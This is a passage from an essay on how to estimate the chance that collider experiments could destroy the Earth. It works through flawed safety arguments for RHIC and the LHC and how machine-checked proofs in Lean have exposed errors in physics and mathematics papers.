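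Komponisto regarded misdirected doubt as a greater danger than overconfidence, and took the idea from Yudkowsky himself. In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a murder in a town of a million people. The police have no clues, but a detective suggests considering one particular resident because he could have done it. Most of the evidence needed to convict that man is needed just to single him out from everyone else, and the detective has none. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in people who point to an open question in evolutionary biology and conclude that a designer may have made life. The open question is a reason to doubt one account of evolution in favour of another, but it doesn't support the idea of a designer.

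This warning applies to the claim that physics is incomplete and colliders may therefore be dangerous. In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* (2008), Ord observes that late nineteenth-century physicists would have calculated that lasers and modern electronics were impossible. Today's physicists know that their theories fail somewhere, because nobody has correctly combined relativity with quantum mechanics. These are good reasons to raise P(not-A), the chance of a flaw, but they are much weaker evidence about P(X|not-A). Lasers were unexpected but did not threaten the planet, and most of the laws that could fill a gap in physics would be equally harmless. In *Unknown unknowns* (2016), the philosopher Robert Crease goes further and complains that people who cite unknown dangers as grounds for closing colliders do science a disservice.

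Yudkowsky's test and his warning are compatible, because a person can be unsure whether a safety argument is sound and still need a specific reason to think that disaster would follow if it were unsound.

### A lottery ticket, a pencil and a new kind of collision

RobinZ considers a lottery with a jackpot of $1 million, in which a $1 ticket has a 1-in-40-million chance of winning. Someone might reason that nobody can be more than 99.99% sure of a calculation. That seems to leave a 0.01% chance of winning, which is worth $100, so everyone should buy a ticket. The mistake is to assume that the ticket is certain to win if the calculation is wrong. Suppose instead that a wrong calculation means a more generous lottery, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning:

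P(win) = 0.9999 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.0001 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.51 × 10⁻⁸

Doubt about the calculation has raised the ticket's chance of winning by less than half a percent. The chance stays tiny because the ticket is one of millions just like it. Alexander adds that the draw may be rigged, but that nobody has more reason to think it is rigged for one player than for another.

He also found an exception. In a lottery with a billion players, the organisers might decide that everyone is a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. This is unlikely, but its probability is probably higher than one in a billion, so it would account for most of any player's chance of "winning". Even in a lottery, then, a specific way for the calculation to fail can contribute more to the probability than the calculated odds do, if its effect on the result is known.

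Ord and colleagues use a dropped pencil to answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But no plausible mechanism links the two, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel out. The probability therefore doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on the difference between the risks of acting and not acting, though this doesn't show that the probability is small.

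Some collisions, such as one that packs many Higgs bosons together, would have no natural precedent. Physicists calculate that such a collision would be too weak to start vacuum decay, but they may be wrong. They know a mechanism by which it could cause disaster, because vacuum decay follows from ordinary quantum theory if empty space is metastable, and current measurements suggest that it is. Anyone who raises the possibility therefore has the kind of evidence that Yudkowsky's detective lacked. Disaster here is not one of millions of equivalent outcomes, as a winning lottery ticket is, and running the machine is more suspect than leaving it off.

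It is much less clear how large the prior should be. In the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, Roko suggested 1 in 1,000, as a guess at how often a small minority of scientists turns out to be right. prase objected that there must be more than a thousand incompatible theories in which the Earth is destroyed, and they cannot all have a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the total would exceed 1. The objection is correct, but it limits only the average probability of these theories. A theory with evidence behind it can be far more probable than the average, and the whole set can still have a substantial probability.

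Roko accepted the objection and proposed counting how often predictions of disaster had come true. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* mentions fears about the first atomic bombs and about three American accelerators, RHIC and those at SLAC and Fermilab. None of these fears came true, but a handful of cases is far too few to support a figure such as one in a million. RobinZ thought nuclear energy was the best comparison for the LHC, on the grounds that it has only a small chance of causing planet-wide devastation, but this doesn't yield a number either.

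A comment on Yudkowsky's *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008) argues that disaster has a low prior probability because simpler laws of physics are more probable. A universe where one rare arrangement of matter sets off explosive change, while similar arrangements do nothing, would seem to need an extra rule about that arrangement, so such universes should be uncommon. The argument has some force against dangers that people invent without evidence, but little against vacuum decay, because the equations that describe ordinary particles already allow empty space to be metastable without an extra rule.

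In another comment on the same post, steven multiplied the chances that the LHC would make black holes, that they would fail to evaporate, and that they would consume the Earth fast enough to matter. He judged the product to be much less than 1 in 10,000. This is a sensible way to treat a known mechanism, as long as each chance is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. He added that unknown dangers need some probability too, and that this is "easier said than done but unavoidable".

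Flaws can be taken apart in the same way, since P(X|not-A) is an average over all the ways in which an argument might fail, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that 60% of flaws are slips in calculation, 30% are errors in the model and 10% are missing laws. Suppose also that the chances of disaster in these cases are one in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Then

P(X|not-A) = 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻³

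The rarest kind of flaw can account for nearly all of the danger. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 97% of it comes from missing laws.

### One run or a million

A ruler who finds one run of an experiment acceptable may want to repeat it, and the total risk then depends on what the probability of disaster represents. Suppose that it represents real chance, so that each run is a fresh draw with the same probability of disaster, p. The chance of at least one disaster in n runs is

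1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of one in a million per run, a million runs have a 63% chance of ending in disaster. Multiplying the risk per run by the number of runs would give 100%, which is too high, but this method is a good approximation when the result is small.

The probability might instead represent ignorance of a single fact. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the laws of nature make the experiment fatal every time, and otherwise it is always harmless. The risk of the first run is still one in a million, but so is the total risk of a million runs, because if the first run is harmless, the rest will be too.

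Between these extremes lies a disaster that the laws may or may not permit, and that is rare even if they do. Quantum processes are often like this, because the laws fix only the chance of each outcome. Let h be the probability that the laws permit the disaster, and r the chance that it happens in any one run if they do. The total risk over n runs is

h × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

If h and r are both 1 in 1,000, the first run again has a risk of 1 in a million. The total risk grows with further runs but can never exceed h.

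| Number of runs | Fresh draw each time | One unknown fact | Possible but rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If we set aside the complication that nobody would survive to observe a disaster, harmless runs are evidence that the laws don't permit one. In the intermediate case, 1,000 harmless runs lower the probability that the laws permit the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700, and 10,000 lower it to about 1 in 22 million. But a good record is weak evidence against a very rare disaster. If r is one in a billion, even a million harmless runs lower that probability by only a thousandth of its value. What counts as a run also matters. The LHC's planned programme included about 10¹⁷ collisions in each main detector, so an outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance per collision would be practically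 certain to occur.

A flaw in a safety argument is mostly of the "one unknown fact" kind, because every run that relies on the argument shares the flaw. The error term for the whole programme therefore cannot exceed P(not-A), the chance that the argument is flawed, however many runs there are. The calculated risk has no such limit if it comes from quantum chance. In Ord and colleagues' example, a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ per run is negligible beside an error term of 10⁻⁶. But the calculated risk adds up to 10⁻⁶ over a thousand runs and 10⁻³ over a million, which is as large as the error term could ever become, so refining the calculation becomes worthwhile again in a long programme.

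The error term itself can build up across different experiments. If a superintelligence ran a million of them, each with its own safety argument and an error term of one in a million, and the flaws were independent, the chance of a disaster would again be about 63%. To keep the total at one in a million, each experiment would need an error term of about one in a trillion. The total would be smaller if all the arguments depended on the same doubtful law, because they would tend to be right or wrong together.

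### What a superintelligence could change

A superintelligence could lower P(X|not-A) without making its argument any more likely to be sound. It could work out what would happen for each way the argument might fail, and redesign the experiment so that most of those failures did no harm. For example, building the machine far from any inhabited planet would help against black holes and strangelets, but would hardly help against vacuum decay.

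A superintelligence could also approach dangerous conditions in small steps. One person who replied to *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* points out that scientists often detect a new phenomenon while its effects are still too small to be dangerous. The main exceptions they give involve something like an arms race, such as the diseases that Europeans carried across the Atlantic, which killed most of the people they reached. Vacuum decay could be another exception, because a bubble just below a critical size collapses, while one just above it never stops growing. Collapsing bubbles might leave detectable traces, but an experimenter would have to know what to look for.

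Better reasoning could raise P(X|not-A) even while making the experiment safer. In the example with three kinds of flaw, suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the superintelligence then eliminates slips in calculation. The chance of a flaw falls to 4 in 10,000. But a quarter of the remaining flaws are missing laws, so P(X|not-A) rises from about 0.1% to 0.26%. The error term stays at about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, because the slips contributed almost nothing to it. *Should We Ban Physics?* considers a policy of avoiding all new physical situations until a species is intelligent enough for "error-free cognition". If that means just reasoning without slips, waiting would remove only the least dangerous flaws.

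The example of the million experiments gives a similar result. If the superintelligence made mistakes in only 1 in 1,000 of its safety arguments for harmless experiments, 999 of those arguments would be flawed, as would all 1,000 for dangerous experiments. Given an unnoticed flaw, the chance of disaster would be about one half. Safety then depends on noticing that an argument for a dangerous experiment doesn't work. A reasoner that is good at this will rarely let such an argument through, and may find the danger instead.

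A superintelligence might also discover mechanisms that nobody now suspects. Ord and colleagues trace the idea of stable strange matter to a 1984 paper by Edward Witten. Before physicists thought of it, the strangelet disaster had no more support than the pencil disaster. If a superintelligence found several new mechanisms like this, it would have to raise its estimate for any experiment that might trigger them, at least until it had ruled them out.

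The superintelligence could not, however, expect in advance that its estimate would rise. Komponisto points out that anyone who expects to change their mind later should do so now. Suppose that P(X|not-A) is 1 in 1,000 before the search for mechanisms, and that the search has a 1% chance of finding one that would raise it to 5%. That possibility already accounts for half of the current estimate, since 1% of 5% is 1 in 2,000. If the search finds nothing, P(X|not-A) should fall to about 1 in 2,000, or by less if the search might have missed a mechanism.

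## Evidence from nature and the mistakes found in it

Evidence from nature could make much of that search for mechanisms unnecessary. If collisions like those in a new machine have already happened many times without harm, physicists can call the machine safe without listing every way it might be dangerous. They have argued this way since 1983, and critics have examined their arguments unusually closely. The resulting corrections are the best record we have of how often experts get a safety argument for a doomsday experiment wrong.

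### The cosmic-ray argument

Piet Hut and Martin Rees published the original version of this argument in *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983), which asked whether an accelerator could start vacuum decay. If collisions above a certain energy can create a growing bubble, it would expand at nearly the speed of light. A bubble that began almost anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us, would therefore have arrived by now. Hut and Rees used measurements of cosmic rays to estimate how many natural collisions of that energy had taken place in the region. None of them can have started a bubble, because we are still here. If the natural collisions far outnumber the planned ones, the accelerator is very unlikely to be the first to start one.

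Jaffe and colleagues rechecked the numbers for RHIC and estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in our past light cone at RHIC's energy or above. Cosmic rays contain about five gold nuclei for every million iron nuclei, and a gold collision needs two of them, which cuts the count by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁰. Gold's greater mass cuts it by another factor of 30. That leaves roughly 10³⁵ gold collisions, against 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years of RHIC. Nobody had measured the share of gold at such high energies, but even if the estimate were too high by twenty orders of magnitude, natural collisions would still far outnumber RHIC's. For protons, Hut and Rees concluded that even collisions above 10⁸ TeV (trillion electronvolts) had happened often enough to count as safe, and the LHC's design energy is only 14 TeV.

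The argument appeals to anyone who distrusts theory, because we don't need to know whether empty space is metastable or how a bubble would form to use it. It does assume that natural and artificial collisions are equivalent, but this is fairly easy to accept for vacuum decay, since a growing bubble would be just as destructive whether it began in a collider or in a collision between two cosmic rays.

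### Strangelets, the Moon and exploding stars

Equivalence is harder to establish for strangelets. The Moon is the obvious place to look because it has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, and a single dangerous strangelet might have converted the whole Moon into strange matter.

Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. If collisions only make strangelets that are nearly at rest relative to the colliding pair as a whole, a strangelet made at RHIC would come out slowly and could settle in the surrounding material, but one made on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light. Atomic nuclei tend to break up if they hit each other at more than about a tenth of that speed, and a strangelet should be about as fragile. The Moon would therefore break up the strangelet before stopping it,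 and could have survived any number of them.

To close the gap, Dar and colleagues considered pairs of cosmic rays that meet almost head-on in space. They used the measured number of iron nuclei in cosmic rays and the proportion of nuclei as heavy as lead, which they extrapolated to RHIC's energy, to calculate how often two heavy nuclei collide in a way that would leave a slow strangelet. Gas between the stars would stop the strangelet within about five million years, and it would later become part of a new star. If p is the probability that one collision makes a strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p of them. One would be enough to convert the star, in an event resembling a supernova. Our galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues judged that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that rate by half. So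 p must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and with 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC must be below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this calculation. A 1-in-10,000 chance of error in one step would be 50,000 times the annual limit.

Dar and colleagues called their limit "fool-proof" and said that it made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. But Kent pointed out that if the risk were at the limit, running for that long would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of at least one.

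### A "comfortable margin of error"

Jaffe and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every strangelet would emerge at rest relative to the colliding pair, so they kept the Moon argument. They assumed that a small share of the strangelets made on the Moon would be slow enough to survive. They then calculated limits on the risk from ten years of RHIC, using several choices of which natural collisions to treat as equivalent to RHIC's. Some of these collisions were at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, where they expected strangelets to form more easily. The table gives the limits. Their report first appeared in October 1999, and the revised version appeared in May 2000.

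| Collisions treated as equivalent | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The bottom row is the closest match to RHIC. In the first version, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the two middle cases left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

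Kent later suggested how four distinguished physicists might have come to write this. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then in the 10⁻⁴ case about 10,000 of them should have survived on the Moon. The Moon's chance of escaping them all would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of safety. If RHIC instead has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon is one, and the Moon's chance of escaping is e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk that small. If this is what happened, the physics was fine and the mistake was in a short piece of reasoning about probability at the end.

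After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the remark about a comfortable margin. They also tightened the limits tenfold, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and emphasised that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the limits. By Kent's measure, the weakest of the revised limits still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to have it reauthorised. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised report.

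Kent measured the risk by multiplying the limit by the world's population. He reports that Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, thought this "absurd". Kent agreed that a limit is not an estimate, but anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance by itself has to be willing to accept the worst case it allows.

Kent also made a mistake, doubling the weakest of the revised limits when he copied it. It remained in his published paper for about eleven years, until the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked him about it in 2015. The mistake did not affect his argument.

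### Ways around the limits

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways both limits could fail. The Moon argument fails if iron nuclei are a poor substitute for gold, or if strangelets emerge at different speeds from those Jaffe and colleagues assumed. The supernova argument depends heavily on the speed below which a strangelet survives a collision. Dar and colleagues assumed this was a tenth of the speed of light. Their limit varies with the cube of this speed, so if the true value were a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit would be a thousand times weaker.

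The supernova argument also fails if strangelets are unstable but fairly long-lived. One that lasted more than a millionth of a second and less than a million years could start converting the Earth, but in space it would decay long before it became part of a star. The argument would fail too if strangelets became harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the main element in space, and grew only when they absorbed heavier nuclei like those on Earth.

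Kent also questioned the belief that positively charged strangelets are harmless. Their charge repels other nuclei under ordinary conditions, but the pressure inside the Sun would overcome this repulsion. A spacecraft built partly from old detector components could in principle carry a strangelet there. Kent thought the danger was small, but neither safety study had discussed it.

In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that unstable strangelets would undermine the supernova argument, but replied that the Moon argument would be unaffected because a strangelet there would have as much time to react as at RHIC. They said a sceptic would therefore need to make two unlikely assumptions together, and called the strangelet speeds needed to defeat the Moon argument "bizarre". Kent answered that unusual speeds are unnecessary, because the Moon argument also fails if only collisions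 between gold nuclei make dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

Neither side had shown that RHIC was dangerous. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, RHIC to make one, and that lump to have a negative charge. Theory counts against all four conditions. But the dispute changed the grounds for confidence. Physicists had turned to nature because they wanted a check that did not depend on their theories, and by May 2000 the main report was relying on theory to make up for gaps in that check.

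### What survival can prove

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a more general problem called an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where no disaster has yet happened. If vacuum decay destroyed 999 of a thousand inhabited regions of space, everyone in the remaining region would find that their planet had survived for billions of years, exactly as they would if vacuum decay never happened. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the Earth's survival does not rule out vacuum decay sterilising a typical region as often as every 10,000 years.

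The problem is most serious for Hut and Rees's argument. Nobody can look for regions that vacuum decay has destroyed, because light from the event would arrive only just ahead of the bubble. The supernova argument avoids the problem, because people on Earth could see a distant star explode and survive to count it. The Moon is a doubtful case, because if it had exploded as Dar and colleagues describe, probably nobody would be here to notice.

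Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a limit that would avoid the bias. If disasters were frequent, they reasoned, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be so unusual that they could exclude such a τ with 99.9% confidence. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had claimed that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, and Tegmark and Bostrom used this to arrive at a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

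Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the derivation contained a "fundamental error". A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. Suppose observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, and compare a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang with one that formed after 9 billion. Both have to survive for 4.6 billion years, so they have the same chance of producing observers, however common disasters are. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence of how often disasters happen. The factor e^(−t/τ) is correct only for a disaster that could have ruined the planet's future location at any time since the Big Bang.

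Vacuum decay is such a disaster, because the Earth could never have formed if a bubble had passed through this part of space first. Tegmark and Bostrom had also mentioned a separate reason for confidence about the other dangers: no other planet in the solar system has become a black hole or a ball of strange matter. Their revision dated 18 December 2005 deals with Kent's main objection by relying on surviving planets and old stars for those dangers and using the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

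The revision kept the figure of 10⁻¹² a year, which Kent had criticised on other grounds. He argued that, under cautious assumptions, the work of Jaffe and colleagues shows only that accelerators are ten times less likely than nature to cause a disaster. That would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. He also disputed that even 10⁻¹² was "reassuringly small" when the whole future of humanity was at stake.

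For vacuum decay alone, the factor of 1,000 is much too cautious. About 10³⁵ natural gold collisions have occurred over the history of the universe, outpacing RHIC's by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. Combined with a limit of one natural disaster in a billion years, that would put the risk of vacuum decay from RHIC below about 10⁻²³ a year. But this figure depends on a model of planet formation and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers, and the chance that one of these is wrong is far larger than 10⁻²³.

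Ord and colleagues noted that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in its safety case. They added that the gap was corrected as soon as it was found, but Kent's reply shows that at least the first version of the correction was also faulty.

### Three arguments about black holes

By the time the LHC was nearly ready, the main worry was black holes. According to Ord and colleagues, the theoretical papers on making them had not treated them as a hazard, because the papers all assumed the holes would evaporate at once. Then some physicists proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, and critics asked how anyone could take the answer for granted.

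Cosmic rays do not directly show that black holes made at the LHC would be safe, because the black holes that cosmic rays make might fly straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated that one with a mass of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could produce, would start with at least 7,000 times its rest energy. They answered the critics with three arguments, each meant to hold even if the one before it fails.

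The first is that the black hole would evaporate. Giddings and Mangano admit that Hawking's original derivation relied on apparently invalid assumptions, since it involved waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. But other physicists have since reached the same result by methods that avoid this problem. Quantum theory also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation, which is that an object decays unless a conservation law forbids it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no conserved quantity that ordinary particles could not carry away.

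The second argument is that even if black holes are stable, most of them would start with an electric charge, because they form from pairs of charged quarks. A charged object loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop a black hole of up to about 7 TeV with a single unit of charge, and the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. Cosmic rays should have made many such black holes, yet the Earth and the Sun have survived. The argument fails only if stable black holes lose their charge almost immediately. They could do this by pulling pairs of particles out of empty space, but this process follows from quantum principles like those behind evaporation, and no known consistent theory allows one without the other.

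The third argument assumes that a black hole could be stable and neutral, and so could cross the Earth or the Sun without stopping. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap one. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its ordinary form to the stronger form that extra dimensions would give it. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two results applies at every distance.

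Giddings and Mangano were as cautious about stars as about the Earth. They assumed the slowest possible growth in a star. Despite mounting evidence to the contrary, they also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, because heavy nuclei would make fewer black holes. The growth calculation depends little on the black hole's interior, since a tiny hole can become dangerous only by attracting matter from distances much greater than its own size, where the physics is well tested.

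This structure is a clear improvement on the RHIC studies. Dar and colleagues' argument was a single chain of about 30 steps, so one bad step could break it, whereas here a disaster requires three separate failures. The layers reduce the risk less if one mistake could defeat several of them at once. The first two are plainly related, because a discovery that overturned the theory of evaporation would cast doubt on the theory of how black holes lose charge. The third relies on different physics, but it still depends on cosmic rays making the same black holes as the LHC.

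### An error rate from a handful of cases

Expert arguments from nature have repeatedly been wrong. The Moon argument left out the speed of the strangelets, and the physicists who made it then misjudged what their numbers meant. The supernova argument left out unstable strangelets. The argument from the Earth's survival did not account for the selection effect, and the first attempt to repair it applied one formula to disasters it did not fit. The simple cosmic-ray argument did not cover fast, neutral black holes. If such arguments had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, finding this many flaws would be almost impossible, even allowing for how hard critics looked. The chance of a serious flaw in a single, newly published argument of this type is therefore much higher than 1 in 1,000.

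No correction overturned the conclusion that the colliders were safe. Some weakened or removed a limit, but none revealed a likely route to disaster, and physicists usually had another argument for safety. A single argument is therefore much more likely to be flawed than the conclusion is to be false.

Nobody can calculate either chance precisely from so few cases. The arguments share authors, data and methods, so they are not independent, and critics chose to examine them because they looked important or doubtful. The count also depends on whether an overconfident phrase is as serious as a missing mechanism. The record itself is subject to a selection effect, because nobody would have survived to report a conclusion that was fatally wrong. Any reasoner that judges itself by its past successes has to work out how this affects the value of a good record.

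Most of the people who found the flaws had no part in the argument they corrected, and the checking depended on people like Kent choosing to do it. Courts did not contribute, because the lawsuits over the LHC failed on jurisdiction and, as Johnson (2009) reported in *The Black Hole Case*, none had led to a ruling on whether the collider was dangerous.

### Where natural precedent runs out

Kent's most important point in 2000 was that data alone cannot establish any limit, because someone has to decide which natural events are equivalent to the experiment, and that decision is a theoretical claim. Jaffe and colleagues made such a claim when they argued that the danger depends on how tightly a collision concentrates its energy, not on the total. They remarked that if total energy were the measure, a baseball player hitting a fast pitch would be performing a far more dangerous experiment than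 any accelerator. They were surely right, but they knew this from physics rather than from counting collisions.

A single judgement of this kind can change a limit greatly. Dar and colleagues also considered collisions between lead nuclei at the LHC, which have about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays become much rarer as their energy rises, so the limit was about 50,000 times weaker than for RHIC, or roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, which they did not consider good enough. But if collisions between iron nuclei are as likely to make strangelets as those between lead nuclei, the limit improves by eleven orders of magnitude. The astronomical data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a belief about nuclear physics.

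The same calculation shows that as machines reach higher energies, there are fewer natural collisions to compare with theirs. Some engineered events, such as Strumia's meeting of a thousand Higgs bosons, appear to have no natural counterpart. A superintelligence could measure cosmic rays more accurately, survey more white dwarfs and examine more possible loopholes than human physicists have. This would strengthen the case for experiments that resemble something in nature, but it would not directly support an experiment without a natural counterpart.

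## What machine-checked proof removes and what it leaves

The safety argument for an experiment with no counterpart in nature consists entirely of theory, modelling and calculation. Computers can now check the mathematics in it far more reliably than human referees can. Physicists and mathematicians have begun to check published work this way, and have found errors that stood for decades.

### How a proof checker works

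A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are widely used examples. Users accept a few axioms without proof, define numbers, functions and more complicated objects, and then prove theorems about them. Every step must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem by a fixed rule of logic, so an author cannot skip a step because it seems obvious. Formalization means translating ordinary mathematics or physics into a formal language.

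In Lean, the statement of a theorem describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each proof is the kind of object its statement describes. Other parts of Lean help users find proofs, but faults in those parts do little harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

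The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a simple program can check the work of a far more intelligent author. This partly answers the worry that nobody could check a superintelligent ruler's reasoning. The Lean developers give a human example in a talk. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs, and in 2020 he challenged others to formalize it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections, although its members did not fully understand the proof.

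When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated premises. In pure mathematics the premises are usually uncontroversial. A theorem about an experiment needs premises about the physical world. For example, it might prove that no bubble of lower-energy space will grow if certain equations govern the fields and the machine does no more than specified. The kernel cannot confirm such premises. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) explains that deciding whether the definitions express the intended physics and whether the model fits the world takes scientific judgement and observation.

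### A false theorem about two Higgs fields

In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the accepted theory of particles that adds a second set of Higgs fields. Their main theorem gave a condition for the model's potential to be bounded from below. The potential is the energy of the fields at each of their possible values. If it has no lower bound, the fields can always fall to a state of lower energy, and empty space cannot be stable.

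The paper became a standard reference. Twenty years later, Tooby-Smith set out to add its results to Physlib, a library of physics written in Lean (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026). He chose the paper because its mathematical style should have made the work easy and an error unlikely, but he found that its main theorem was false.

We can describe any values of the two doublets by an overall size K₀, which is zero or positive, and a direction k, a list of three numbers whose length as a vector is at most 1. The potential is then

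V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

J₂ comes from the model's mass terms, and J₄ comes from the terms in which the fields appear to the fourth power. The potential V is bounded from below if a single number c is less than or equal to V for every size and direction.

Within one direction this is easy to test. If J₄ is positive, the squared term wins as K₀ grows, so V cannot fall for ever. If J₄ is zero, V cannot fall for ever unless J₂ is negative. The 2006 paper claimed that the whole potential is bounded from below exactly when every direction passes this test. Tooby-Smith calls the test condition C:

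for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0

Every bounded potential satisfies condition C, but some unbounded ones do too, because the condition applies to each direction separately. In a direction where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the minimum of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). This minimum is finite in each such direction, but it may become arbitrarily low as the direction changes, which would leave V unbounded.

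Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of k. J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ is then zero, and so is J₂. Condition C therefore holds. But in a direction at a small angle θ from that one, with k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, the lowest value of V is about −1/θ². This is about −100 at 0.1 radians and −10,000 at 0.01 radians, and it falls without limit as θ shrinks.

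A correct condition has to cover all directions at once. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the potential is bounded from below exactly when there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0 and, if J₂ < 0, J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄. He also proved in Lean that his counterexample satisfies condition C but is not bounded from below.

He does not expect the error to have done much damage. It affects only marginal potentials, those on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists use only the fourth-power terms, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. But a safety argument could depend on a boundary case, because whether empty space is metastable also depends on the shape of a Higgs potential.

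Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error anyone has found in a physics paper through formalization. The paper was among the first research-level physics papers anyone tried to formalize, and he worries that many others contain similar errors. One case cannot establish a rate, but he was not looking for a doubtful paper when he chose this one.

The developers of an AI system for formalizing papers have since tried it on their own work. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that the system proved all twelve results in a paper on optimal transport exactly as printed. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

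### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a machine-checked proof of a much larger result, the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes a kind of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

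Most of the errors found in the published articles were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depended. The theorem itself is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how they proved it a different way.

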